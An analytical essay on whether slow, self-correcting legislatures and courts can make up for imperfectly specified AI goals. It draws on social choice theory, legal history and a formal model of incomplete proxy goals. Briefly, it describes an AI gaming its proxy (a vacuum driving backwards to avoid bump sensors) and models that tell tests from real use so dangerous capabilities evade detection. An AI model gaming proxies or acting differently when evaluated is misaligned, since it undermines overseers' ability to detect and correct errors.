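# Can slow, correctable institutions make up for imperfect value specification when AI acts quickly?

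## The argument about slow institutions and fast machines

Value specification is the task of stating, in rules, training or a numerical goal, what an AI system should aim at and what it should avoid. Nobody knows how to do it completely. Lawmakers have faced a similar difficulty for much longer, since statutes also try to put what people want into words and also leave things out. Yet countries with badly drafted laws mostly keep functioning. One explanation is that legislatures and courts move slowly and can correct their mistakes, so an error in the wording is usually fixed before it causes the most harm it could. Whether that explanation still holds when AI systems carry out imperfect instructions, quickly and in enormous numbers, depends on both the computers and the institutions.

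### Goals that leave something out

In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, the security expert Schneier (2021) describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose makers wanted to stop it knocking into furniture. They marked it down each time its sensors registered a bump, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. The number of registered bumps was a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in that leaves out part of what people care about, in this case whether the vacuum was still hitting the furniture.

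The makers can fit a rear sensor, but Schneier replies that this removes one trick and leaves others to be found, because people never list all the exceptions they would insist on if they thought of them. "Any goal we specify will necessarily be incomplete," he writes. He wrote this before language models became good at guessing what a request leaves unsaid, and a current system told to spare the furniture would very likely understand what was meant. Understanding helps less when people keep rewarding the wrong thing. In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the goals that matter, such as reducing reported crimes rather than preventing crime. A reader commented that a system could reduce reported crime by making the report forms longer.

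### Wants that run in a circle

Better measurement would close many of these gaps, but it would not help if a group has no consistent set of wishes. Suppose three neighbours have the money for one project on a vacant plot.

- Ana ranks the playground first, then the car park, then the garden.
- Ben ranks the car park first, then the garden, then the playground.
- Chloe ranks the garden first, then the playground, then the car park.

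They vote on the options two at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer the playground to the car park, Ana and Ben prefer the car park to the garden, and Ben and Chloe prefer the garden to the playground. Each neighbour's ranking is sensible, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published this in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the general form, in which a third of the group holds each ranking.

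To match what the majority wants, a programmer's numerical goal would have to score the playground above the car park, the car park above the garden, and the garden above the playground, which no three numbers can do. The programmer has to drop at least one of these requirements, and whichever project then scores highest, two of the three neighbours would prefer the same alternative. Preferences like these, which no single ranking of the options can satisfy, are called inconsistent. One person can have them too, for example by preferring the better-paid job to the one near home, the one near home to the interesting one, and the interesting one to the better-paid one.

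The argument does not depend on such circles being common, because values can clash without them. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin the view that values such as liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, permanently conflict, and that democracy's merit is that today's decision can be challenged tomorrow. Wichers objects that an AI system has to optimise for something, and that "the losing side of an algorithm has no standing." Her example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested in 2024 on more than 5,700 people. It drafts statements that a divided group can endorse, so its designers had chosen agreement as the aim before anyone used it.

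Her objection goes a little too far. People who lose by an algorithm can still complain, sue its operator or vote for somebody who promises to regulate it. They have standing in the ordinary institutions, and what they need is for those institutions to act in time. (Why revision works in a democracy, when it does, is a matter for the next section; Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, even suggests that the existence of many overlapping majorities may make majority rule less of a problem.)

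### The premises

In outline the argument runs as follows.

1. Every stated goal is imperfect. It leaves out something people care about, or it settles a conflict in a way that some of them reject.
2. Legislatures and courts work anyway, because people find the errors and revise them before they do too much harm.
3. AI multiplies the harm that an error does within the same response time, meaning the time people need to notice an error, decide what to do and make the decision take effect.
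4. So the margin for correction shrinks or vanishes. That margin is the room an error leaves for people to notice and stop it while they can still put the harm right.

The claim that every goal is imperfect rests partly on logic, as in Condorcet's cycle, and partly on the observation that real goals leave out important things. That observation is very well supported, but it has exceptions. Schneier points out that in chess the rules, the objective and the feedback are all exact. The claim should therefore be limited to goals that concern life outside games.

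The claim that legislatures and courts correct themselves in time is empirical and easier to assume than to show. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes it, arguing that even narrow, well-meant laws can outlive their usefulness and distort a whole field of conduct. It adds that American agencies face so many procedures, analyses and court challenges that a new rule may assume "a world that no longer exists by the time the rule arrives." *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, in which amendment, repeal and interpretation keep the content of the law up to date, although it concedes that legal responses to new technology tend to come late, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Both accounts may be right, since a judge can reinterpret an old statute in a single case while an agency is still drafting its replacement. The claim also depends on how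 much harm counts as "too much harm", and somebody who lived for thirty years under a bad law may not agree that the institutions worked.

The claim about AI is that it raises the harm an error does per week while the response time stays the same. Both parts are empirical, and one could be true without the other. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) compares the timescales on which AI agents adapt (milliseconds) with those of people (days or weeks) and institutional rules (months or years). The 2.6 billion milliseconds in a month overstate the practical gap, because each step of machine learning is a minute adjustment and a meaningful change in behaviour takes a great many of them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason to expect slow responses. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence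 about their risks emerges slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed.

But the people who correct errors can use AI too. Schneier thinks the American tax authority could not cope with dozens of newly discovered loopholes, let alone thousands, but he also expects legislators to be able to use AI to search a tax bill for loopholes before they pass it. He thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run, and that the danger lies in the transition, when all the old rules are still in force and nobody has searched them. If he is right, institutions will eventually respond faster too, and the argument will hold for only a few years or decades.

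The premises are enough to conclude "shrinks", but concluding "vanishes" also requires facts about how much harm accumulates in a given case and how much of it is permanent.

### What the multiplication amounts to

A small sum shows how the premises work together. Suppose a system gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and people need eight weeks to stop it. The number of wrong decisions is the error rate times the decisions per week times the number of weeks:

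- at 1,000 decisions a week, 0.01 × 1,000 × 8 = 80;
- at 1,000,000 decisions a week, 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 8 = 80,000.

The system's error rate and the institution's response time are the same in both lines. To get back to 80 wrong decisions, someone would have to stop the larger system within about 81 minutes, or its makers would have to cut the error rate from one in 100 to one in 100,000. Cutting it tenfold would still leave 8,000 wrong decisions.

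The comparison is a little unfair to machines, because a thousand offices that each decided 1,000 cases a week by hand, with the same error rate, would also get 80,000 wrong in eight weeks. But clerks are expensive, so a government or company that has to pay them will make fewer decisions than one that does not. The clerks' mistakes would also differ from office to office, whereas a faulty rule in a single system makes the same mistake in every case it applies to. A uniform mistake can affect everyone at once, but it is also easier to recognise as a mistake, and one repair stops it everywhere.

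The sum treats all wrong decisions as equally bad and lets them add up in a straight line, which real harms often refuse to do. (A mathematical model, discussed further on, replaces it with a formal condition on how fast corrections must come.)

### Speed, scale and irreversibility

Discussions of AI and institutions often fail to distinguish speed, scale and irreversibility. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier imagines machines that discover flaws in laws and markets "at computer speeds" and exploit them "at computer scale", while people continue to patch them at human speed. Speed is how soon a decision takes effect and how soon the next one follows. Scale is how many decisions or people a single error affects. Harm is irreversible if people can neither undo it nor fully compensate for it once they have found the error.

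Any of these can occur without the others. A chess program moves in a fraction of a second and injures nobody. A mistaken pension formula may operate only once a month and underpay millions of people, whom the state can then repay. A surgeon who removes the wrong kidney has acted slowly and only once, but the harm is permanent. In the calculation above, only the scale changed. Whether 80,000 wrong decisions are a disaster depends on what the decisions are about. Eighty mistaken deportations may be much worse than 80,000 mistaken parking fines, which can be refunded.

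AI can be fast in two senses. A deployed system may act so quickly that a great deal happens before anyone can intervene. Developers may also replace systems so quickly that a court, after two years of proceedings, rules on a product that is no longer in use. The pacing problem is about fast development. Fast action is a separate problem, because even a legislature that kept perfectly up to date with the technology would be too slow to stop a trading program from losing a fortune in one morning.

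Irreversible harm can also happen slowly. In Christiano's scenario, people notice for a while that their proxies are going wrong, and they improve them or add restrictions. Gradually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to repair, and people may never all agree that things have gone badly wrong. This forecast is contested, and several replies to the post argue that the intermediate stage would be brief or unstable. But it does show that slowing the machines down would not be enough if people also lost the ability to see what was wrong.

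### Wiener's bottle factory

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) set out much of this argument. Wiener's example was programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and instruction, could beat the person who had programmed them. He granted that people can eventually understand any machine, but the machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. Criticism then comes too late to be useful, as when a driver reacts after the car has hit a wall.

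Wiener argued that to interfere in time, people need both the power to change the machine's course and the information that a change is necessary. He compared lacking this information to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the patient's muscles are sound but he gets no signal of their position, so he cannot stand. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner can stop production at any time, but he may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Productivity was a proxy for profit, and it stopped serving that goal without his knowing. The factory isn't especially fast, but it makes bottles faster than the owner learns that they won't sell.

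Wiener drew his best-known conclusion from this. If people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable", they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it." Taken alone, this demands perfect value specification, which the first premise rules out. But it can also be read as a reason not to start such a machine at all, since nobody can be quite sure of the purpose. Defenders of slow, correctable institutions need this second reading, and they must still show that interference remains possible.

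Wiener also claimed, more generally, that two controllers working on very different time scales will have serious difficulty working together, whichever is faster. In his example the human is the faster one, because an individual scientist works quickly compared with the development of science, for which fifty years is a short time. This seems too strong as a general law. A thermostat reacts within minutes and the householder adjusts it perhaps twice a year, but the arrangement works well because the thermostat can do very little damage between adjustments. A difference in speed becomes dangerous when the faster controller can do a lot before the slower one acts again.

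### Questions for each case

We can look up how much a system does in the interval, at least afterwards. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, defined a decision as easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs, which they can remove quickly and at little expense (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). He feared that new technologies tend to fail this test. Early on, people can change a technology but do not know what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is plain, control has become "costly and slow", as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes from his book. In 1908, for example, people could still have easily redesigned the motor car, but they could not have foreseen what it would do to the air. Response time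 is therefore not fixed. The eight weeks in the sum above might apply in a system's first year but grow to two years by its tenth, when many other arrangements depend on it.

Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that a developer cannot tell how much to spend on it without forecasting how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge had declared such forecasts impossible. The criticism is fair, and dated records of actual errors partly answer it. The same questions therefore apply to each of the cases that follow: when did the error begin, when did somebody notice it, when did somebody stop it, when did anyone repair the harm, and what stayed unrepaired?

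In Wiener's factory, output began to exceed sales, but the owner did not notice for six months. He could then have stopped the line the same afternoon, unless he was already bankrupt. Schneier recounts a similar delay at Volkswagen, where engineers programmed engine software to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. The cheating stayed hidden for years, until 2015. Problems with AI could also go unnoticed for a long time. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape detection before release.

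It also matters who noticed the error, because the people it hurts usually know about it well before anyone with the power to stop it does. For some purposes, the time between those two dates is the most informative figure. Repair needs similar care. Money returned with interest counts as repair if it covers the whole loss, but if someone lost their home before the refund came, the refund covers only part of the loss and the rest counts as unrepaired.

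## How legislatures and courts cope with inconsistent preferences

When a parliament's preferences form a cycle, like those of the three neighbours with their vacant plot, some majority would always vote to replace the law the parliament has just passed. If this makes its decisions meaningless, revising them corrects nothing. But the cycle may also give the losers a reason to put up with the result and try again, which would help keep revision going.

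### Riker on the will of the people

The American political scientist William Riker attacked populism in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he defined populism as the belief that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, divides Riker's attack into five claims. Majority preferences can form a cycle. When they do, the order of the votes can decide the outcome. Voters can gain by misrepresenting what they want. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. As a result, nobody can infer from an election result what the voters wanted.

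The order of votes can decide which option the neighbours choose. If Ana chairs the meeting, she can put the car park against the garden first. The car park wins, then loses to her playground. Ben can get his car park by holding it back until the garden has beaten the playground, and Chloe can get her garden in the same way. A chair has even more power when policy has two or more dimensions, such as taxes and defence. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* explains the "chaos theorem", under which whoever sets the agenda can usually lead sincere voters through a series of majority votes to any policy, even one they all like less than some other available policy.

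Riker called such outcomes arbitrary. *Can Populism Be Defended?* points out that he meant they cannot reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they are random. He still valued elections because they let voters remove officials, but he insisted that there was nothing correct about their choice to do so. On this view, a democracy keeps changing its decisions without necessarily improving them, and the premise that legislatures find and correct their errors would fail.

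Riker's logic is sound, but he seems to have been wrong about how often the problem he describes arises. He argued that manipulated outcomes are meaningless and that, because nobody can tell which outcomes were manipulated, honest ones are meaningless too. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* objects that this treats a possibility as a fact. Mackie reports that researchers who measure real voters' preferences find no cycles, or trivial ones, and that common voting rules tend to produce the same result when applied to real preferences.

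Buchanan (2003), in *Public Choice*, uses the example of high, medium and low spending on schools. For majority preferences among three voters to form a cycle, one voter would have to like low spending best, high spending next and medium spending least, which is an unusual ranking. If the options lie along a line and everybody likes them less the further they are from a favourite, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. This guarantee fails when the options differ on several dimensions, so cycles remain possible in legislatures that trade one issue against another.

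### Miller on why losers keep playing

In 1954, Buchanan asked whether a voting cycle might be a good thing. A stable majority would permanently impose its will on the people it outvoted, whereas rotation would let them win later. Miller generalized this into an argument about democratic stability in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983).

The pluralist theory of democracy holds that a country is more stable if its divisions cut across each other. In such a country, a person's religion is a poor guide to her region, job or party. Her opponent on one issue is her ally on another, so she has less reason to hate him, and she wins some of the time. *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller, 1992) shows how this spreads satisfaction more evenly. If 60% of voters are on the majority side of each of two issues, and they are the same people both times, 60% get everything they want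 and 40% get nothing. If the issues cut across each other perfectly, 36% win on both, 48% win on one and 16% lose on both. The average voter gets her way 60% of the time in both cases, but the average distance from that mean, on a scale from 0 (losing on both) to 1 (winning on both), falls from 0.48 to 0.288 when the issues cut across each other.

Crosscutting issues make cycles more likely because voters care about them to different degrees. Suppose the neighbours join the town council and vote on Sunday trading and a fireworks display. Ana favours both. Ben wants the fireworks but cares much more about keeping Sunday free of trade. Chloe wants Sunday trading but cares much more about stopping the fireworks. Each proposal would pass by two votes to one if voted on separately. But Ben and Chloe would each rather have neither than both, so they agree to reject both. Ana then offers Chloe Sunday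 trading without fireworks, which they both prefer to nothing. Once that has passed, Ana and Ben add the fireworks, so the council has again approved both proposals. Political scientists call Ben and Chloe's agreement a coalition of minorities, because each of them gives up a position that has majority support to win on one that does not.

When majority preferences form a cycle, no voter can lose every comparison or win every comparison. Miller proves this by noting that a voter who lost every comparison would have exactly the reverse of the majority's ranking, and a voter who won every comparison would have the same ranking as the majority. An individual's ranking is never circular in this model, so in either case the majority's ranking could not be circular. In the vacant plot example, each neighbour wins two of the three comparisons and loses one.

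So today's losers always have something to hope for, which gives them a reason to keep "playing the game" rather than overthrow it. The pattern of preferences that makes individual decisions unstable may therefore make the political system more stable. If so, Miller suggested, a single consistent ranking for all of society may not be an ideal worth endorsing.

### Do the losers need a cycle?

Mackie replies that majority rule cannot both give every minority a real chance of a comeback and avoid extreme outcomes. If majorities could be led anywhere, any extreme minority might win, and people would resent such arbitrary results far more than they enjoyed their own chance of a comeback. Miller had anticipated this worry and argued that voters who think ahead will usually keep the outcome in a small region near the centre of opinion. But then an extreme minority has almost no chance of turning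 its defeat into victory.

Turnover does not require a cycle, either. Mackie places five voters like the spots on the five face of a die. The middle voter can form six different majorities with two of the others, and all six will choose the middle voter's policy, so the majority's members can change while the policy stays the same. Miller's own 1992 results also support this point, since with four or more options there may be no cycle and yet nobody who always loses. His estimate of how common cycles are is also less credible now, because it assumed that every possible ranking is equally common. Later work found that even a slight departure from this assumption makes cycles rarer as the number of voters grows.

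In practice, losers have better reasons for hope. Mackie lists recessions, wars, failed policies and incompetent governments, all of which change voters' minds. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, leaves out preferences and imagines a country that picks its government by tossing a coin. Suppose there are ten tosses, each with one unit of benefits to divide, and the winner takes 70%. A party that has just lost the first toss can expect 0.3 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.8 units if it accepts the result, whereas a party certain to lose every toss would get only 3. If rebelling were worth 4 units, only the party certain to lose would gain by it.

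So Miller's conclusion is more secure than his argument for it. But the conclusion is about whether the system survives, and a system can survive for a very long time without correcting anything. Losers who stay will complain, bring lawsuits and stand for office, which gives people who notice errors a way to act but does not ensure that the next law will be better than the last. In one of Miller's own examples, five voters decide three issues. Two voters win on every issue and the other three each lose on two, so everyone wins something but most voters lose most of the time.

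### The case for delay and small steps

The older arguments for slow government deal with error more directly. *The Federalist* is a series of essays published in 1787 and 1788 in support of the American Constitution. Number 63, probably by James Madison, defends the Senate as a second chamber. It argues that the people will sometimes passionately demand measures they will later regret, and that a calmer body can delay the decision until they have reconsidered. Number 62 criticizes laws that change so often that nobody who knows the law today can guess what it will be tomorrow. Madison therefore wanted delay partly so that laws would be revised less often.

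In Federalist No. 73, Alexander Hamilton defended the presidential veto by arguing that errors become less likely the more often people examine a measure and the more their situations differ. He admitted that a veto would sometimes stop a good law, but thought the benefit of stopping bad laws would outweigh this loss. His reasoning does not depend on how long the review takes, so three groups with different interests who examined a bill in one week would satisfy it better than three like-minded groups who took a year.

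Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, was not very impressed by the quality of its laws. In *Democracy in America* (1835) he wrote that the Americans' great privilege was being able to make mistakes they could repair. This line, usually quoted as praise of democracy, follows his warning that a democracy learns the truth only from experience, and that many nations may perish while they wait for the consequences of their errors. He thought the Americans could safely wait because they had no powerful neighbours and plenty of land. In terms of the argument about AI, they had a large margin for correction, which came from their geography as much as from their constitution.

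To keep that margin large, the philosopher Karl Popper recommended piecemeal over utopian engineering in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Utopian engineering rebuilds a whole society according to a plan, while piecemeal engineering changes one institution at a time and attacks the most urgent evils first. If a new unemployment insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and the reformers can tell what caused it, which they could not do if everything had changed at once. The piecemeal method also suits a public with inconsistent preferences, because people agree more easily that something is an evil than on what an ideal society would look like.

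Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, thought that officials mostly work like this already. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he described how they choose among a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, watch what happens and choose again, without first ranking their values. Two officials can agree to extend a pension scheme even if one cares about poverty and the other about votes. In a 1979 sequel, Lindblom added that small steps can follow each other quickly because they are small, and that a rapid series of them may change a country more than an occasional large reform. Both he and Popper require each step to be small and someone to look at the result before the next one, but neither requires government to be slow.

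Making policy in small steps reveals errors only if the harm appears soon after the step and someone with influence sees it. A policy whose damage takes thirty years to appear will pass every check before then. If an institution is wrong as a whole, minor adjustments may only make it more tolerable.

### Rules for changing rules

Each of these writers assumed that a society can change its laws on purpose. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained what this requires. He imagined a community with rules about what people must do, such as paying debts and not stealing, but no rules about those rules. Nobody could repeal a custom that had become harmful, so it would last until people gradually stopped observing it. Hart's remedy was rules of change, which give some person or body the power to introduce new rules and abolish old ones. The community also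 needs a rule of recognition, so that people can tell which rules are valid, and rules of adjudication, which empower somebody to decide whether a person has broken a rule.

A legislature can act faster than custom. How fast depends on the rules for changing laws, and most countries make some laws harder to change than others. Buchanan and the economist Gordon Tullock defended this arrangement in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that bare majorities may settle everyday questions, provided that far more people agree on the constitution that limits what those majorities can do.

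Two American examples show how much longer it can take to reverse a constitutional amendment than an ordinary law. In July 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and charged the better-off among them an additional tax, which infuriated them. In August 1989 a group of pensioners in Chicago chased the car of the congressman who chaired the committee responsible, and that December Congress repealed most of the law, 17 months after passing it. The ban on alcohol was in the Constitution, where changes need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The states ratified it in January 1919 and did not repeal it until December 1933, although widespread drinking had made its failure obvious for much of that time.

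### How courts narrow and overrule

Judges also revise the law, but only when somebody brings a case. Under the doctrine of precedent, a court follows the legal reason for a higher court's decision in an earlier case with similar facts. It can avoid doing so by distinguishing the earlier case, which means identifying a significant difference in the facts or the law and holding that the old rule does not apply. The precedent remains in force but covers fewer situations. A court with enough authority can instead overrule the precedent, declaring that it is no longer law.

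Hart's rules of change include whether a court may overrule its own decisions, and judges have disagreed about this. In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that its own decisions bound it, and it kept this rule until 1966. During those 68 years, only Parliament could correct the Lords' mistakes.

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) built a mathematical model in *The Evolution of Common Law* to find out whether distinguishing improves the law even when judges are biased. In a dog-bite case, for example, the first court holds owners liable if the dog's aggressiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold. Ponzetto (2010) shows in *Political Economics* that a judge biased towards owners prefers a threshold of λπ/(1 + λπ), and one biased towards victims prefers λ/(π + λ). Here λ weighs the two kinds of mistaken judgment against each other, and π measures how polarised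 the judges are. If both mistakes are equally bad (λ = 1) and π is 3, the judge biased towards owners sets the threshold at 0.75 and the one biased towards victims sets it at 0.25. An unbiased judge, for whom π is 1, would choose 0.5.

Suppose a judge who favors dog owners decides the first case. A later judge cannot simply lower the threshold but can, with some effort, distinguish the case by introducing another fact, such as whether the victim provoked the dog. The law then has one threshold for provoked dogs and another for unprovoked ones. The later judge may well do this for biased reasons, but the law now takes account of a relevant fact. Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that the law becomes more precise on average, and that when judges lean in different directions, their biases tend to offset one another. They call this result the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo.

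The result holds only on average, while a litigant is subject to the law as it stands on a particular day. It also depends on judges disagreeing, because if they all favoured owners, each new distinction would favour owners too. Finally, the result concerns distinguishing rather than overruling. Overruling need not bring in any new fact, so a court whose majority keeps changing might alternate between two crude rules indefinitely.

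Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, tested whether a legal rule became stable in practice. They chose the economic loss rule, under which someone who has lost only money, without injury or damage to other property, generally has to rely on a contract and cannot sue for negligence. For instance, a flat owner with a badly built roof may be unable to sue a subcontractor she has no contract with. The study covered 461 decisions by state appeal courts in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005. The law did not converge on a stable rule, and it developed differently in different states. The claims that plaintiffs chose to bring affected how it developed.

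Posner had helped popularize the idea that judge-made law tends towards efficiency, so he was not looking for this result. It covers only one rule, and failing to converge is not quite the same as failing to correct errors, since a good rule might need to change as the building trade does. But it weakens the case for expecting courts to reach the right answer if given time. They may have had too few chances, since 461 decisions in 36 years, spread evenly over 50 states, come to about one per state every four years, and each judge sees only the dispute that the parties have brought.

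### From Plessy to Brown

The most famous American correction took much longer, nearly 58 years. In 1890 Louisiana passed a law requiring separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. A group of black citizens in New Orleans organised a challenge, and in 1892 Homer Plessy let himself be arrested for sitting in the wrong carriage. On 18 May 1896 the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to one in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, approving "separate but equal" facilities. The Court rejected this doctrine for state schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* on 17 May 1954.

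Hardly any of that time was spent noticing the error. Justice John Marshall Harlan predicted in his dissent that the decision would come to look as bad as the Court's defence of slavery in 1857. The people harmed had noticed the error before the case began, but they lacked the power to correct it. Louisiana adopted a new constitution in 1898 that kept most black citizens from voting. The number of black voters on its electoral rolls fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, which left the state's legislators with little to fear from them.

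The correction eventually came through the courts, which began by narrowing the "separate but equal" doctrine. Lawyers from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People brought cases in which the separate facilities were plainly unequal or did not exist. In 1938 the Supreme Court held that Missouri could not meet its duty to a black applicant by paying for him to study law in another state. In 1950 it found that a new law school for black students in Texas could not equal the University of Texas, partly because of qualities that cannot be measured, such as reputation. By 1954 little of the doctrine was left to defend in higher education. Textbooks say precedent should work in this gradual way, but the change came too late to help anyone who had left school in 1920.

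Brown v. Board of Education did not take effect in 1954. A year later the Court told local authorities to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", and many of them delayed. In the 1963–64 school year, just over 1% of black pupils in the eleven former Confederate states went to school with white pupils. The figure rose sharply only after Congress, in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools. Nobody could restore the education that three generations of pupils had lost. Plessy paid a $25 fine and died in 1925, and the governor of Louisiana did not pardon him until 2022.

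The slowness of courts does not by itself explain the 58 years between Plessy v. Ferguson and Brown v. Board of Education, because the Supreme Court has also corrected itself in three. In June 1940 it let a Pennsylvania school expel two Jehovah's Witness children who refused on religious grounds to salute the flag. Mobs attacked Witnesses in many parts of the country. In 1942 three justices who had voted for the decision said they had been wrong, and in June 1943 the Court overruled it. The Witnesses were a small and unpopular minority, so the size of the group alone does not explain the difference. But they could vote and publish, newspapers reported the violence, and two new justices had joined the Court. Very little depended on the flag salute, whereas whole states had organised their schools, trains and hospitals around segregation.

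### Slavery and the losers who left

Slavery is a harder case for defenders of gradual revision, since American institutions never ended it peacefully. By 1860 the United States held almost four million people in slavery. They had no vote and no standing in court, yet under the Constitution three-fifths of their number counted toward their owners' states' seats in Congress. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery.

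The Constitution did allow amendments, but three-quarters of the states had to ratify them, and 15 states allowed slavery. Together, those 15 could have blocked an amendment abolishing slavery until the Union had 60 states, which it still does not have. A requirement of broad consent is meant to protect minorities, but here it protected slaveholders from having to end an injustice.

Six weeks after the slaveholders finally lost a presidential election, in November 1860, South Carolina declared that it had left the Union, and ten other states followed. This is roughly what one would expect from Przeworski's sum. Free states were growing faster than slave states, so the South's leaders expected to lose permanently on the question they cared about most. Divisions over slavery, region and party had also come to coincide, so preferences no longer cut across each other. The Civil War killed more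 than 600,000 soldiers, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865, when the defeated states were in no position to block it.

Legislatures can do better, as when the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire without a civil war. But it did so only after a large revolt in Jamaica, and it paid £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The American case doesn't count as a correction that slow institutions made at their own pace, and abolition in 1865 came too late for the people who had already died in slavery.

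### Is it the slowness that helps?

Slow institutions usually have other features that might explain why they work. In *The Inefficient Courtroom*, Bleckley (2025) observes that a jury trial divides the work so that no one person makes the whole moral decision. The lawyers argue, the judge keeps them to the law, the jury decides and a stenographer makes a record for any appeal. This limits the damage that one lazy or corrupt person can do. The duplication makes trials slow and expensive, but Bleckley treats the slowness as a result of the robustness rather than its cause.

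If a legislature waits two years before any vote takes effect and does nothing in the meantime, a bad law will start two years late. Its repeal will also start two years late, so the law will do harm for just as long as it would have without the wait. Good laws will arrive late as well. The wait is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to find out what is wrong with the proposal, and if the people who find out can stop it.

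The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in 1896 that taxes and spending should need nearly unanimous approval, so that no majority could enrich itself at the expense of the rest. As Buchanan recounts, Wicksell saw that requiring full unanimity would end in stalemate, and suggested a threshold such as five-sixths. Such a threshold gives a minority a veto, which protects people from new harms but also makes it harder to change laws that already harm them. In January 1922 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make lynching a federal crime. It was not the kind of hasty measure that Madison wanted the Senate to slow, but Southern senators filibustered it that year, and they or their successors blocked similar bills for decades. Congress finally passed such a law in 2022.

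*When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) distinguishes limits on majorities that are essential to democracy, such as those that protect minority rights, from limits that subvert it by distorting political competition. Lumping them together leads people to defend outdated institutions along with valuable ones. Both kinds slow a majority down, but the right to speak, vote and sue helps people hurt by an error get it corrected, while a veto for those who profit from the error makes correction harder.

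Delay is valuable in itself, or very nearly, when a decision's effects cannot be undone. On 4 August 1964 the American navy reported that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two of its destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Within hours the commander on the scene cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful, and historians now generally agree that no attack took place that night. On 7 August, without waiting to establish what had happened, Congress authorised President Johnson to use force, by 416 votes to none in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. It repealed the resolution in January 1971, but by then more than 50,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese had died. The commander's doubts already existed when Congress voted. A few weeks of hearings could have revealed them, but only if someone had asked for the cables, and Johnson might have gone to war anyway.

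## A mathematical model of correcting an incomplete goal

How long people can take to make a correction depends on how much happens before they make it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this for a machine that pursues an incomplete goal. They prove that under certain conditions the machine eventually does unlimited damage if nobody revises the goal, but that regular revisions can prevent this if the machine changes the world slowly enough between them.

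### A goal that covers part of what matters

The model describes the world by L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. In the paper's main example, a system recommends content to users, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. A state, s, is a list of values for all the attributes. The person's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, where C is a function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i also cannot fall below a floor, bᵢ.

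The person cannot list everything she cares about, just as a contract cannot cover every event. She therefore gives the machine a proxy goal, Ũ, that includes only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The machine changes the state step by step to raise Ũ towards its highest feasible value.

If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its floor (Theorem 1). If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on one in the proxy, and score higher. Ending at the floor may do no great harm, since the floor may be quite high.

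Theorem 2 states when the harm has no limit. Take any level of utility u, however low, and consider the states that are both feasible and at least that good:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Suppose this set is compact for every u. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or has utility below u. Then for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy with J < L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that if the floor bₖ is below B, pursuing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, someone could construct an incomplete proxy that a machine can pursue indefinitely while utility keeps returning to u or above.

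Diminishing returns are a typical reason for compactness. A first increase in ad revenue may be worth a small loss of diversity, but each further increase is worth less or requires a larger loss of diversity. The theorem holds regardless of how the machine searches or which attributes the designers mention, but it doesn't establish when the damage will occur.

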